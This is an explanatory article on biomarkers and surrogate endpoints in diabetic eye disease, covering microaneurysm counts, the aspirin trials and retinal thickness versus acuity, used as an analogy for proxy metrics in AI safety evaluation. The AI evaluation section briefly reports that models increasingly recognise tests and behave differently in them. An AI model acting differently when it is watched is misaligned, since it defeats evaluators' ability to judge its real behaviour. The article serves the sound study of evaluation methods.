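# When a valid biomarker is not a valid endpoint: diabetic eye disease and the choice of proxy metrics in AI safety evaluation

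## Markers, surrogate endpoints and outcomes, in the eye and in AI testing

Diabetic retinopathy is the damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensing tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the leading causes of blindness among working-age people. About a third of people with diabetes have signs of it. *Characterization of Risk Profiles for Diabetic Retinopathy Progression* (Cunha-Vaz and Mendes, 2021) puts the share who develop a sight-threatening form at 10%.

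In diabetic eye disease, small red dots usually appear on the retina years before the patient has any trouble reading, and an eye doctor can count them in a photograph. A trial that waits for people to lose their sight needs many patients and several years. Researchers testing aspirin counted the dots instead because the trials could finish much sooner. But a drug might lower the count without helping sight, and the count alone can't show whether that has happened.

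People who test AI systems for safety have a similar problem. They want to know whether a system will do serious harm or help someone else do it. They don't want to cause such harm as an experiment, so they measure a substitute, such as a signal inside the model, its score on a biology exam, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or how it behaves in a staged scenario. Medicine has dealt with such substitutes for decades and has fairly precise terms for them.

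### Biomarkers and endpoints

The standard definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016). It is part of BEST, a shared vocabulary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain. A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process, or a response to a treatment or other exposure. Blood pressure and the number of red dots on the retina are both biomarkers. The definition excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives, which are clinical outcomes.

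An endpoint is narrower than an outcome. It is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyze statistically to answer a particular question, and a good definition specifies the measuring tool and the timing. A clinical endpoint reflects how patients feel, function or survive. An example would be losing at least 15 letters on an eye chart within two years.

A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that takes the place of a clinical endpoint in a trial. It doesn't measure the benefit that patients care about. Researchers use it because they expect a treatment's effect on it to predict that benefit. The Working Group distinguishes three grades, according to how good the grounds for that expectation are:

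- A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.
- A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or epidemiology, but too little clinical data behind it. The FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval on the strength of one, and has required companies to run confirmatory trials afterwards.
- A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. The FDA can approve a drug on it without asking for further studies that show the benefit directly.

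Hemoglobin A1c is a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists a reduction in it as a validated surrogate for fewer small-vessel complications of diabetes, which include retinopathy. This doesn't validate other markers of diabetes, or hemoglobin A1c for every purpose. Regulators accept a marker for a stated context of use, meaning a population, a kind of intervention and a decision. A measure that is good enough for choosing a dose in an early trial may be useless as grounds for approval.

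### Three claims about a marker

Calling a marker "valid" can mean any of three things. The first is a claim about mechanism, that the marker shows a certain process is under way. The second is about prediction, that people with more of the marker are more likely to have the outcome later, which makes it a prognostic marker. The third is about intervention, that changing the marker with a particular treatment changes the outcome. Only the third claim justifies using the marker as a surrogate endpoint.

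Each of these claims can hold without the next. Wet pavement shows that it has rained but not that the river will flood. A high reading on the river gauge does predict a flood, but pushing the needle down won't prevent it. Opening a sluice gate also lowers the reading, and may well prevent the flood. The claim about intervention therefore concerns a marker together with a particular way of changing it, so evidence from one treatment may not apply to another that works differently.

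The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group gives a cautionary example from cardiology. After a heart attack, having more than ten premature heartbeats an hour strongly predicts sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, the drugs encainide, flecainide and ethmozine substantially suppressed these beats but markedly increased mortality. The marker had a plausible mechanism and predicted death well, but it was still a bad guide to treatment. The Working Group suggests this can happen because a drug often acts through several mechanisms at once, and some of its effects on the patient bypass the marker.

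The three claims also need different evidence. Laboratory work and tissue samples can establish a mechanism. Showing that a marker predicts an outcome requires following people over time. The claim about intervention generally requires several randomized trials that measure both the marker and the outcome, and statisticians have developed formal criteria for judging the match. Observational studies can support that claim, but the Working Group considers them generally insufficient on their own.

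The one exception is that regulators may accept a marker on less trial evidence if it lies directly in the path of the disease or is the disease itself. The Working Group gives the example of slower decline in kidney function, which counts as a validated surrogate in trials of drugs for progressive kidney disease. Every common marker of retinopathy lies somewhere between high blood sugar and blindness, so the exception might also apply in the eye, depending on how the disease progresses from one to the other.

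### From high blood sugar to lost sight

A fine mesh of capillaries feeds the inner retina. Endothelial cells line each capillary, and the tight junctions between them form the blood–retina barrier, which keeps blood plasma out of the nerve tissue. Cells called pericytes sit around the outside and help support the vessel wall.

The damage starts in the walls of the retina's capillaries. Tuli, Moroz and colleagues (2026), in *The Central Role of Oxidative Stress in Diabetic Retinopathy*, trace it to reactive oxygen species, by-products of metabolism that build up in the retina when blood sugar stays high. These injure the endothelial cells and set off reactions that kill pericytes.

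A weakened capillary wall can then bulge outward into a microaneurysm, the red dot in the photograph. The Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a landmark American trial, defined a microaneurysm as a red spot with sharp edges and a longest dimension under 125 microns (an eighth of a millimeter), as Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) recount in *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms*. A microaneurysm is usually the first change a doctor can see, but other changes come earlier. Cunha-Vaz and Mendes report that newer instruments can detect altered nerve function, a leaking barrier and closed capillaries in eyes that still look normal.

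Next, the tight junctions loosen, and plasma and fats leak into the tissue. Meanwhile, other capillaries lose their cells and close. The patches without blood flow grow, and the capillaries that remain open widen and carry blood straight across them without supplying the tissue in between. The oxygen-deprived retina releases vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF), a protein that makes blood vessels grow. VEGF also increases the leakage by loosening the junctions further, and over time it contributes to more capillary closure. Tuli and colleagues describe a loop in which VEGF and oxidative stress keep increasing each other.

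The disease can then cause loss of sight in two main ways. In macular edema, leaked fluid collects in the macula, the small central area of the retina that people use for reading and recognizing faces. This can happen at any point in the disease, even in an eye with few visible vessel lesions. In proliferative retinopathy, VEGF makes fragile new vessels grow from the retina and the optic nerve. These vessels can bleed into the gel that fills the eye, and the scar tissue that grows with them can pull the retina off the back wall.

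Until one of these happens, the patient may notice nothing. Ryan Barunas, who has type 1 diabetes, described his case at a workshop on trial endpoints (Levine, Myers and colleagues, 2023, *Report From the 2022 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Diabetic Retinal Disease*). In 2017, when he was 31 and had no symptoms, his doctor found swollen vessels in his left eye at his annual eye examination. Two days later he had his first injection of a drug that blocks VEGF, and laser treatment followed. He still lost side vision in that eye to a detached retina, and two years later he woke with blurred sight in the other eye, where the retina had also detached.

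Most eyes with early retinopathy never develop a sight-threatening complication. Cunha-Vaz and Mendes give a cumulative rate of 14–16% for eyes with mild retinopathy, against about 58% for those with moderate to severe retinopathy. They also followed eyes with minimal retinopathy for two and for five years and sorted them into three patterns. About 40% showed mainly nerve-cell loss and rarely came to serious harm. Roughly 30% had mainly leakage, with a fairly high risk of mild, manageable edema. The remaining 30% or so had active small-vessel disease and the highest risk of both clinically significant edema and proliferative retinopathy.

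This is why the exception for markers "in the path" doesn't settle much here. A microaneurysm is good evidence that diabetes is damaging capillaries. But the disease can then progress in different ways, many of which don't lead to blindness, and a drug could act on microaneurysms without affecting whatever determines which course the disease takes.

Macular edema is much closer to vision loss, and researchers often list it among the "vision-threatening complications", but it is still an intermediate state. The outcome is what the person can see, and swelling is a change in tissue. Drying out a macula won't bring back light-sensing cells that have already died in it. BEST's "intermediate clinical endpoint" category covers early measures of a clinical outcome, such as how much exercise a heart-failure patient can tolerate. Fluid in the retina doesn't belong in that category because it is a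 biomarker, however close it is to vision loss.

### How doctors measure sight, swelling and severity

For sight, trials mostly use the ETDRS letter chart. It has five letters in each row, with even spacing, and *Validity of digital measurement of visual acuity and contrast sensitivity* describes rows that shrink by a constant ratio. Because the ratio is constant, researchers can express acuity on a logarithmic scale:

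logMAR = log₁₀(smallest angle the eye can resolve, in sixtieths of a degree)

Each letter is worth 0.02 on the logMAR scale and each row 0.1, so losing 15 letters, or three rows, raises logMAR by 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, the person now needs letters twice as large.

That doubling has become the usual threshold. At the 2022 workshop, Wiley Chambers of the FDA, giving his own views, said that trials in macular edema could use a gain of at least 0.3 logMAR, or preventing a loss of that size. He pointed out that acuity often determines whether someone may drive, and so whether they can live independently. Smaller changes are harder to interpret because, as *Minimum Detectable Change of Visual Acuity Measurements Using ETDRS Charts* explains, all acuity measurements have some error, so a the score may shift slightly even when the patient's eye has not changed.

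Acuity counts as a clinical outcome because reading letters is something a patient does. But the chart tests only central vision, and Barunas's lasting complaints include a narrow field of view and glare at night. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* (Levine, Markel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a second workshop, where Chambers said that the FDA also accepts other measures of visual function, including a loss of sensitivity of more than seven decibels across a defined area of the visual field. Even a real clinical endpoint therefore involves a choice about which part of vision to measure.

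Swelling is easier to measure. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to image a cross-section of the retina, and software measures the thickness at the center of the macula. *Microaneurysm Turnover in Mild Non-Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy is Associated with Progression* uses a common cut-off for edema that involves the center, at least 290 microns in women and 305 in men. The ETDRS used an older method, in which graders viewed pairs of photographs in three dimensions to judge whether the retina was thickened at or near the center. Jennifer Sun of the Joslin Diabetes Center told the 2023 workshop that doctors use OCT thickness every day, in care and to look for early signs that a drug is working, but that its correlation with visual quality of life is too weak for a trial meant to win approval.

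Specialists at a 1968 meeting at Airlie House in Virginia standardized a classification of retinopathy, which the ETDRS adapted. A photographer captures seven standard fields of the retina, each 30 degrees wide. Graders then look for microaneurysms, hemorrhages, irregular veins and other lesions, note how many quadrants show them, and assign a severity level. Trials report how many steps an eye has moved up or down. For everyday use, most doctors prefer a five-stage international version, which ophthalmologists applied as follows in *Prevalence and risk factors of diabetic retinopathy among Chinese adults*.

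| Stage | What the doctor sees |
| --- | --- |
| No retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only |
| Moderate non-proliferative | More than mild, less than severe |
| Severe non-proliferative | Any one of: more than 20 hemorrhages in each of four quadrants; definite beading of the veins in two; prominent abnormal small vessels within the retina in one |
| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel of the eye or just in front of the retina |

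The international scheme records macular edema separately, so an eye can have a low grade and a badly swollen macula.

The severity scale has better standing with regulators than thickness does. According to Chambers, a change of two levels is enough for a treatment given to one eye, and three levels for a drug that reaches both. He told the 2023 workshop that what mattered was the scale's ability to predict outcomes 10 to 15 years later. At the same meeting, the French ophthalmologist Ramin Tadayoni objected that the predictions are out of date. A grade that carried a 50% risk of proliferative disease within a year in the older literature carries a risk of around 10% or 15% in new studies. Other participants wanted new data on progression under modern diabetes treatment. Even a well-established prognostic marker needs rechecking when the patients and their care change.

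### What an AI safety evaluation measures

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has abilities or tendencies that could lead to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe several kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as multiple-choice questions. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the system misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, for instance with only an internet search. Field-testing follows a system in real use. Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar tests for major decisions about releasing a model. However, test conditions differ from real use, and models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*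 (2026) reports that evaluations are almost ubiquitous but that a system's practical risks remain hard to judge from them.

Most of these evaluations score a proxy metric, a measured quantity that stands in for a harm nobody has measured directly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail rates, 68% test single, isolated exchanges with a model, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Designers turn an idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then turn the model's replies into a number, so the result is two steps removed from anything that happens to a person. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because the scale usually hasn't been validated against real-world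 outcomes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing what a person and a model can accomplish together instead of scoring the model's output alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines a proxy and its target as diverging when the score improves and the target does not, which can be detected only by measuring the target independently. Eye researchers can measure vision independently with a letter chart, but Yu and colleagues found few safety benchmarks that attempt a comparable check. One exception is MEDFAIR, which links its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

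## Microaneurysm counts and the aspirin trials

In several long studies of diabetic retinopathy, eyes with more microaneurysms, or with a faster increase in them, were much more likely to develop sight-threatening disease. The aspirin trials tested a different claim, that a drug which slows the increase also protects the eye, so they don't show that microaneurysm counts fail to predict the course of the disease.

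### What the count predicts

The best-known evidence comes from southern Wisconsin, where Klein, Meuer and colleagues followed 189 people with diabetes whose only retinal lesions at the start were microaneurysms (*Retinal microaneurysm counts and 10-year progression of diabetic retinopathy*, 1995). They photographed the seven standard fields of the retina at the start, after four years and after ten.

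Eyes that gained 16 or more microaneurysms in the first four years were about 4.6 times as likely to have developed proliferative retinopathy by year ten as eyes with no increase. They were about 9.1 times as likely to have developed clinically significant macular edema (swelling at or near the center of the macula). Eyes whose count had at least tripled were 3.4 times as likely to develop proliferative retinopathy as eyes with slower growth, and 6.7 times as likely to develop the edema.

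The associations remained after Klein and colleagues adjusted for average blood sugar and type of diabetes. The count therefore adds information that a blood test doesn't, rather than only reflecting badly controlled blood sugar, which harms the eye in many ways. The study included only 189 people, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Other groups found the same pattern. According to *The influence of background diabetic retinopathy in the second eye*, microaneurysm counts in the United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study, a long trial of treatment for type 2 diabetes, predicted worsening 3, 6, 9 and 12 years after entry. Sjølie, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Retinal microaneurysm count predicts progression and regression of diabetic retinopathy*, used data from DIRECT, a set of trials of the blood-pressure drug candesartan, to study 893 people with type 1 diabetes and 526 with type 2 who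 had microaneurysms and no other lesions. Higher counts predicted worsening. They were also associated with a lower chance of regression, with hazard ratios of 0.79 in type 1 diabetes and 0.85 in type 2.

The count is therefore a prognostic marker. Both research teams also suggested that it might serve as a surrogate endpoint in some trials, but an association alone can't establish that.

### Lesions that appear and lesions that vanish

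Microaneurysms also appear and disappear over time. One may disappear because the capillary it grew on has closed, depriving the surrounding tissue of part of its blood supply, so the count can fall while the disease gets worse.

Researchers have dealt with this by tracking individual lesions. If F is the number of microaneurysms that appear in a year and D the number that disappear, then:

change in count = F − D

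turnover = F + D

Suppose one eye gains five microaneurysms and loses five others, while a second eye gains and loses none. The count is unchanged in both, but turnover, the number gained plus the number lost, is ten in the first eye and zero in the second. Software measures turnover by lining up photographs from different visits and checking each spot on the retina for microaneurysms that have appeared or disappeared.

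*Microaneurysm Turnover in Mild Non-Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy is Associated with Progression* used this method in 212 people with type 2 diabetes and mild retinopathy. Over five years, 172 of them either completed the study or developed a complication (macular edema or proliferative retinopathy). Of those 172, 27 developed a complication. The researchers had first-year turnover figures for 162 people.

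| Microaneurysms in the first year | Eyes with a later complication (25) | Eyes without one (137) | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New: mean; median (middle half of eyes) | 2.4; 1 (0–3) | 1.1; 0 (0–1) | .086 |
| Vanished: mean; median (middle half of eyes) | 2.2; 1 (0–2) | 1.1; 0 (0–1) | .007 |
| Turnover: mean; median (middle half of eyes) | 4.6; 2 (1–5) | 2.2; 1 (0–2) | .018 |

Average turnover was about twice as high in the eyes that later had a complication. The difference was clearest for vanished lesions, which fits the idea that capillary closure drives the disease. But the two groups overlapped heavily. Their medians differed by one microaneurysm, and at least a quarter of the eyes that later had a complication had a turnover of one or less. A doctor couldn't predict much about an individual patient from these numbers, though they might help a trial recruit people at higher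 risk.

A stricter cut-off better distinguishes people at high risk of progression from those at low risk. *Different retinopathy phenotypes in type 2 diabetes predict retinopathy progression* sorted eyes partly by microaneurysm turnover. In the high-turnover group, 23.2% worsened by two or more steps on the severity scale, compared with 3% and 0% in the two low-turnover groups. According to Modern Retina's *Microaneurysm turnover predicts diabetic retinopathy progression* (2018), an Indian team led by Rajeev Pappuru reported that turnover predicts progression better than a simple count.

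High turnover is a warning in an untreated eye, but after treatment it can be a sign that the drug is working. According to *Role of Microaneurysms in the Pathogenesis and Therapy of Diabetic Macular Edema*, turnover rises after doctors inject ranibizumab, a drug that blocks VEGF, into eyes with macular edema, because more microaneurysms vanish than form. The total count and the swelling go down.

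### Two trials that slowed the count

The idea of treating retinopathy with aspirin began with doctors' impression that severe retinopathy was rarer than expected in diabetic patients who took aspirin for arthritis, according to the National Eye Institute's *Laser Treatment Highly Effective in Treating Diabetic Retinopathy* (1989). There was also a plausible mechanism. Aspirin makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, less likely to clump. *ASCEND-Eye* (Sammons, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes platelet clots in the retina's capillaries as an early hallmark of the disease. The clots cut off the blood supply to small patches of retina, and microaneurysms form.

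The Dipyridamole Aspirin Microangiopathy of Diabetes study (DAMAD) tested this in 475 people with early retinopathy. One group took 330 mg of aspirin three times a day, another took the same dose plus dipyridamole, which also acts on platelets, and a third took a placebo. *Effect of Aspirin and Aspirin Combined with Dipyridamole in Early Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that doctors injected a fluorescent dye into each patient's bloodstream and photographed the retina once a year for three years. The dye makes microaneurysms light up, so the photographs show far more of them than ordinary color photographs do. The investigators counted the microaneurysms in the macular area of the 420 patients who had usable pictures.

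In 1989 they reported the mean increase per year:

- 1.44 microaneurysms on placebo
- 0.69 on aspirin
- 0.34 on aspirin plus dipyridamole

The one-tailed P value was .02. Aspirin had apparently halved the growth in microaneurysms, and the combination had cut it by about three-quarters.

The absolute effect was small. Aspirin alone prevented three-quarters of one microaneurysm a year, or a little over two over the course of the trial. The Wisconsin eyes with the much higher risk had gained at least 16 in four years, even though they were counted on color photographs, which show fewer. Even if the Wisconsin relationship were causal, a difference of two would probably have had little effect on anyone's risk. The DAMAD investigators called the changes "very small" and wrote that the clinical relevance of the drugs had not been established.

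A year later, a trial called TIMAD reported a similar result with ticlopidine, another antiplatelet drug, in 435 people. By 1990, two randomized trials had found that antiplatelet drugs slowed the growth of a marker with a known link to serious disease. On that evidence alone, a doctor might reasonably have started prescribing these drugs to protect the eyes.

### Trials that followed the disease itself

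A much larger trial of aspirin, the ETDRS, was already complete. It began recruiting in December 1979 and randomly assigned 3,711 people at 22 American centers to 650 mg of aspirin a day or a placebo. It also tested laser treatment. Each patient received early laser in one eye and, in the other, laser only if the disease reached a high-risk stage.

Laser treatment worked, but aspirin did not. *Clinical Alert to Ophthalmologists* (Kupfer, Aiello and Ferris, October 1989) reported that aspirin neither altered the progression of retinopathy nor increased bleeding into the gel of the eye. The full report, *Effects of aspirin treatment on diabetic retinopathy* (1991), added that aspirin did not reduce the risk of visual loss in eyes with or without early laser treatment.

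Bergerhoff, Clar and Richter (2002), in *Aspirin in diabetic retinopathy*, later searched for every randomized trial of aspirin in the disease and found three. They couldn't pool the results because the trials had reported different kinds of outcome. A summary of their review, Skyscape's *Aspirin in Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives the relative risk of high-risk proliferative disease on aspirin as 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.11. Of the 4,194 participants it reports, 3,711 were in the ETDRS, 475 were in DAMAD, and the other eight were in a small crossover study. Almost all the randomized evidence on aspirin therefore came from DAMAD, which counted microaneurysms, and the ETDRS, which followed the disease and the patients' sight.

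DAMAD enrolled patients with early retinopathy, while ETDRS participants ranged from mild non-proliferative to early proliferative retinopathy. If platelet clots matter mainly early in the disease, ETDRS participants may have received aspirin too late. Nobody tested this possibility properly for over thirty years.

The ASCEND trial randomly assigned 15,480 British adults with diabetes to 100 mg of aspirin a day or a placebo, to see whether aspirin prevents heart attacks and strokes. Britain's National Health Service photographs the retinas of people with diabetes every year, and researchers at Oxford obtained these screening records for 7,360 of the participants. Their main outcome was "referable" disease, meaning retinopathy or macular changes serious enough for the screening service to send the patient to a specialist.

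In *ASCEND-Eye* (Sammons, Buck and colleagues, 2024), after an average of 6.5 years, referable disease had developed in 539 people on aspirin (14.6%) and 522 on placebo (14.2%). The rate ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.16). Sight-threatening bleeding was rare in both groups, at 0.7% and 0.8%.

This was a fairly sensitive test. Before they knew the results, the researchers had calculated an 81% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in referable disease, and a nearly 100% chance of detecting a 25% reduction. If halving the growth in microaneurysms had also halved the disease, they would have detected the reduction. But they had only a 44% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, so they could easily have missed one of that size. The confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 9%.

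Referable disease is still a grade that someone gives to a photograph. The Oxford team also asked participants about their sight, using a 25-item questionnaire on reading, driving and other daily activities. *Effects of aspirin and omega-3 fatty acids on composite and subdomain scores* (Sammons, Buck and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores among 8,839 people of 87.9 out of 100 on aspirin and 88.2 on placebo, which is no real difference. However, most people scored near the top of the scale and very few had severe eye disease, so only a large effect on sight would have shown up.

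### Chance, a side branch, or the wrong dose

The microaneurysm count improved in DAMAD, but the disease did not improve in the later trials. One possible explanation is that aspirin never affected the count and the DAMAD result was due to chance.

The statistics leave plenty of room for luck. A one-tailed test considers only a difference in the direction that the investigators hope for, which halves the P value. On the usual two-tailed test, .02 becomes .04, just inside the conventional limit of .05. The count also varied enormously from patient to patient. The P value itself gives a rough idea of how much. Assume 140 patients in each of the three groups, and compare placebo with the two treated groups together. The difference in means is about 0.93 microaneurysms a year, and a one-tailed P of .02 corresponds to a difference of 2.05 standard errors:

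standard error ≈ 0.93 / 2.05 ≈ 0.45

standard deviation ≈ 0.45 / √(1/140 + 1/280) ≈ 4.4

So a typical patient's yearly change differed from the average by about four microaneurysms, several times the average change itself. Even on placebo, it would have been quite normal for a count to fall by three in a year. With that much noise, the comparison between aspirin alone and placebo gives a two-tailed P value of roughly .15, which is weak evidence of anything. (The investigators did describe the effect of aspirin alone as significant, so their own test may have been more sensitive than this estimate.)

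TIMAD, which tested ticlopidine, was a second positive trial, and this makes it less likely that both results were due to chance. But ticlopidine acts on platelets differently from aspirin, so TIMAD can't confirm that aspirin in particular slows the growth of microaneurysms.

Alternatively, the drugs may have slowed the rise in microaneurysm counts without affecting the main disease. Platelet clots may cause some microaneurysms, which an antiplatelet drug would prevent, but the damage that leads to vision loss comes mostly from other processes, such as leaking vessel walls and the death of pericytes. This explanation is biologically reasonable, and it would make the microaneurysm count in the aspirin trials a clear case of a prognostic marker that fails as a surrogate.

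One secondary result from ASCEND-Eye makes this explanation less convincing for aspirin. Eyes On Eyecare's *Does aspirin reduce the risk for DR development?* (2024) reports that the rate of worsening by at least one retinopathy grade was 44.0% on aspirin and 43.6% on placebo. In the British system, the lowest step is from no retinopathy to "background" retinopathy, usually because a first microaneurysm has appeared. If aspirin prevented microaneurysms, fewer people on aspirin should have taken that step. This evidence is indirect, because the screening service grades the retina and doesn't count lesions, and a grade is too coarse to register a difference of one or two microaneurysms in an eye that already has several.

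The remaining explanation is that the later trials used the wrong dose or treated people at the wrong stage.

| Trial | Daily aspirin | Stage of disease | What improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAMAD | 990 mg | Early | Microaneurysm count |
| ETDRS | 650 mg | Mild to early proliferative | Nothing |
| ASCEND-Eye | 100 mg | Mostly none or early | Nothing |

ASCEND-Eye largely rules out the idea that aspirin failed in the ETDRS only because patients took it too late, at least if aspirin works through platelets. Most participants had little or no retinopathy when they began, and the 100 mg dose they took is enough to stop platelets clumping. Aspirin also reduces inflammation, but only at higher doses, and the Oxford researchers acknowledged that 100 mg may have been too little for that, as Review Education Group reports. Nobody has run a long trial of high-dose aspirin in early retinopathy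 that measured a serious outcome, so a benefit there remains possible. There is little reason to expect one, since 650 mg a day for years had no effect on more advanced retinopathy.

The DAMAD result seems most likely to be due to luck, perhaps together with a small real effect. If so, the aspirin trials are weaker evidence against using the microaneurysm count as a surrogate than they first appear, because a drug that doesn't change a marker can't show what happens when the marker changes.

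Prescribing aspirin for the eyes based on DAMAD would still have been a mistake, because patients would have taken nearly a gram a day for years with no known benefit to their sight.

### Aldose reductase inhibitors and candesartan

A second class of drugs, aldose reductase inhibitors, reached trials in the 1980s with an even better rationale. Aldose reductase is an enzyme that turns excess glucose into sorbitol, a sugar alcohol that gets trapped inside cells and draws in water. Researchers had found the enzyme in pericytes, which die early in retinopathy. In diabetic animals, the drugs prevented an early change in the walls of retinal capillaries.

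The largest trial tested the drug sorbinil in 497 people who had started taking insulin before age 41. According to the National Eye Institute's *Sorbinil Retinopathy Trial (SRT)* (1999), the trial excluded anyone with more than five microaneurysms in either eye, so treatment started about as early as it could. Pfizer, the manufacturer, halted recruitment in 1985 after several patients in sorbinil trials had serious allergic reactions, and resumed it later that year with a gradually increasing dose. Sorbinil did not prevent retinopathy from progressing.

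*The effect of the aldose reductase inhibitor, ponalrestat* (Arauz-Pacheco, Ramirez and colleagues, 1992) reports an 18-month placebo-controlled trial of ponalrestat, a drug of the same class, in 62 people, 49 of whom completed it. The average microaneurysm count rose from 5.6 to 10.5 on placebo and from 10.3 to 12.7 on ponalrestat. The increase was statistically significant only on placebo, which could easily be misread as evidence that the drug slowed the count.

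But a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in the other don't show that the groups differed significantly. The groups were also hard to compare because the ponalrestat group started with almost twice as many microaneurysms per eye. When the researchers sorted the counts into categories and compared how far patients had moved, the difference disappeared. Progression on the severity scale was practically identical in the two groups (P = 0.96). An even smaller trial of ponalrestat, with 30 patients, found no difference in counts or severity after a year.

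These trials are evidence against aldose reductase as a target, or at least against these two drugs. They don't show much about the microaneurysm count as a surrogate, because there is no good evidence that ponalrestat changed it.

Candesartan comes closer to a real test, because it apparently did slow the marker in a large group of randomized patients. In the DIRECT trials, Sjølie and colleagues found that the drug reduced the risk of a worsening microaneurysm score, which they took as a sign that it helps in the early stages of retinopathy. Yet *Current Advances in Pharmacotherapy and Technology for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that candesartan did not significantly reduce the progression of retinopathy in the same trials.

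This evidence is limited, however. The microaneurysm analysis was done after the trials had ended, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the non-significant result on progression may hide a modest benefit. DIRECT also defined progression as a move up the severity scale, which did not require any loss of sight, so the comparison was between two markers.

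## Macular edema: retinal thickness and sight

Macular edema looks like a better surrogate than the microaneurysm count. The swelling is in the part of the retina that people read with, and treating it saves sight. Trials of edema treatments usually record both retinal thickness and the number of letters a patient can read, so researchers can compare the marker with the outcome in the same eyes.

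The first strong evidence for treatment came from the laser part of the ETDRS. The investigators assigned 754 eyes with macular edema and mild to moderate retinopathy to immediate focal laser, which seals leaking vessels in the macula, and 1,490 similar eyes to deferred treatment. After three years, about 12% of the eyes treated immediately had lost 15 letters or more, compared with about 24% of the deferred eyes. According to the National Eye Institute, focal laser helped so much that in 1985 the investigators began offering it for either eye of any patient whose edema threatened their vision.

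In 2010, large trials began to show that injecting drugs that block VEGF into the eye worked better than laser if acuity was 20/32 or worse (Baker, Glassman and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of Initial Management With Aflibercept vs Laser Photocoagulation vs Observation*). An eye with 20/32 vision needs letters 1.6 times as large as those an eye with 20/20 vision can read. On average, the injections make the retina thinner and improve sight.

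Treating edema can save sight, but thickness can replace the eye chart only if the amount of thinning predicts the amount of sight gained or saved. The ETDRS couldn't test this because its graders judged swelling from photographs and had no thickness measurements in microns.

### Thickness and acuity in the same eyes

Once OCT made retinal thickness easy to measure, Browning, Glassman and colleagues (2007) compared it with visual acuity in 251 eyes from a trial of laser techniques (*Relationship between optical coherence tomography-measured central retinal thickness and visual acuity*). Before treatment, the correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each extra 100 microns of thickness was associated with reading about 4.4 fewer letters on an eye chart. After treatment, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.49.

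Changes in a surrogate have to track changes in the outcome, and the correlation between change in retinal thickness and change in vision was 0.44 at three and a half months. Depending on the visit, vision had improved in 7–17% of eyes although the center of the macula had thickened, and had worsened in 18–26% although the center had thinned.

Those eyes need not be a special group, because a correlation of this size implies that many eyes will move the "wrong" way. If changes in thickness and acuity both followed bell curves centered on zero, the expected share would be:

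share moving the wrong way = arccos(0.44) / π ≈ 0.35

The two observed ranges add up to 25–43%. The assumption is only roughly right, because laser treatment thins the retina on average, but it shows how loose a "modest" correlation is for an individual patient.

The same question arose for the VEGF blockers, which are newer than laser treatment. In a trial known as Protocol T, the DRCR Retina Network, a group of eye clinics that runs trials in the United States and Canada, had compared aflibercept, bevacizumab and ranibizumab in 660 people with edema at the center of the macula. Bressler, Odia and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Change in Visual Acuity and Change in Central Subfield Thickness*, analyzed 652 of the participants.

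| Time since treatment began | People measured | Correlation of thickness with acuity | Correlation of the two changes | Shared variation in the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 weeks | 616 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 1 year | 609 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 2 years | 566 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 11% |

The last column is the square of the one before it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

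0.36² ≈ 0.13

The other 87% of the variation in acuity changes has nothing to do with thickness, at least in a straight-line model. The typical error in predicting a patient's change in acuity shrinks by even less than 13%, because it depends on the square root of what remains:

√(1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.93

Suppose changes in acuity have a standard deviation of 12 letters. A doctor who knows exactly how much the retina has thinned can reduce that uncertainty to about 11 letters.

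Ophthalmology Times' *Central subfield thickness only partially responsible for changes in acuity* (2019) reports that eyes that had thinned by less than 10% were about as likely to have gained ten letters by the second year as those that had thinned by more than 20%. The relationship between thickness and acuity at 12 weeks was stronger in eyes that began with extremely swollen maculas, 650 microns or more, than in those that began between 350 and 450.

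Macular edema can follow a blocked retinal vein as well as diabetes, and *Correlation between change in central subfield thickness and change in visual acuity* reports correlations of about the same strength in three aflibercept trials for edema caused by a blocked vein.

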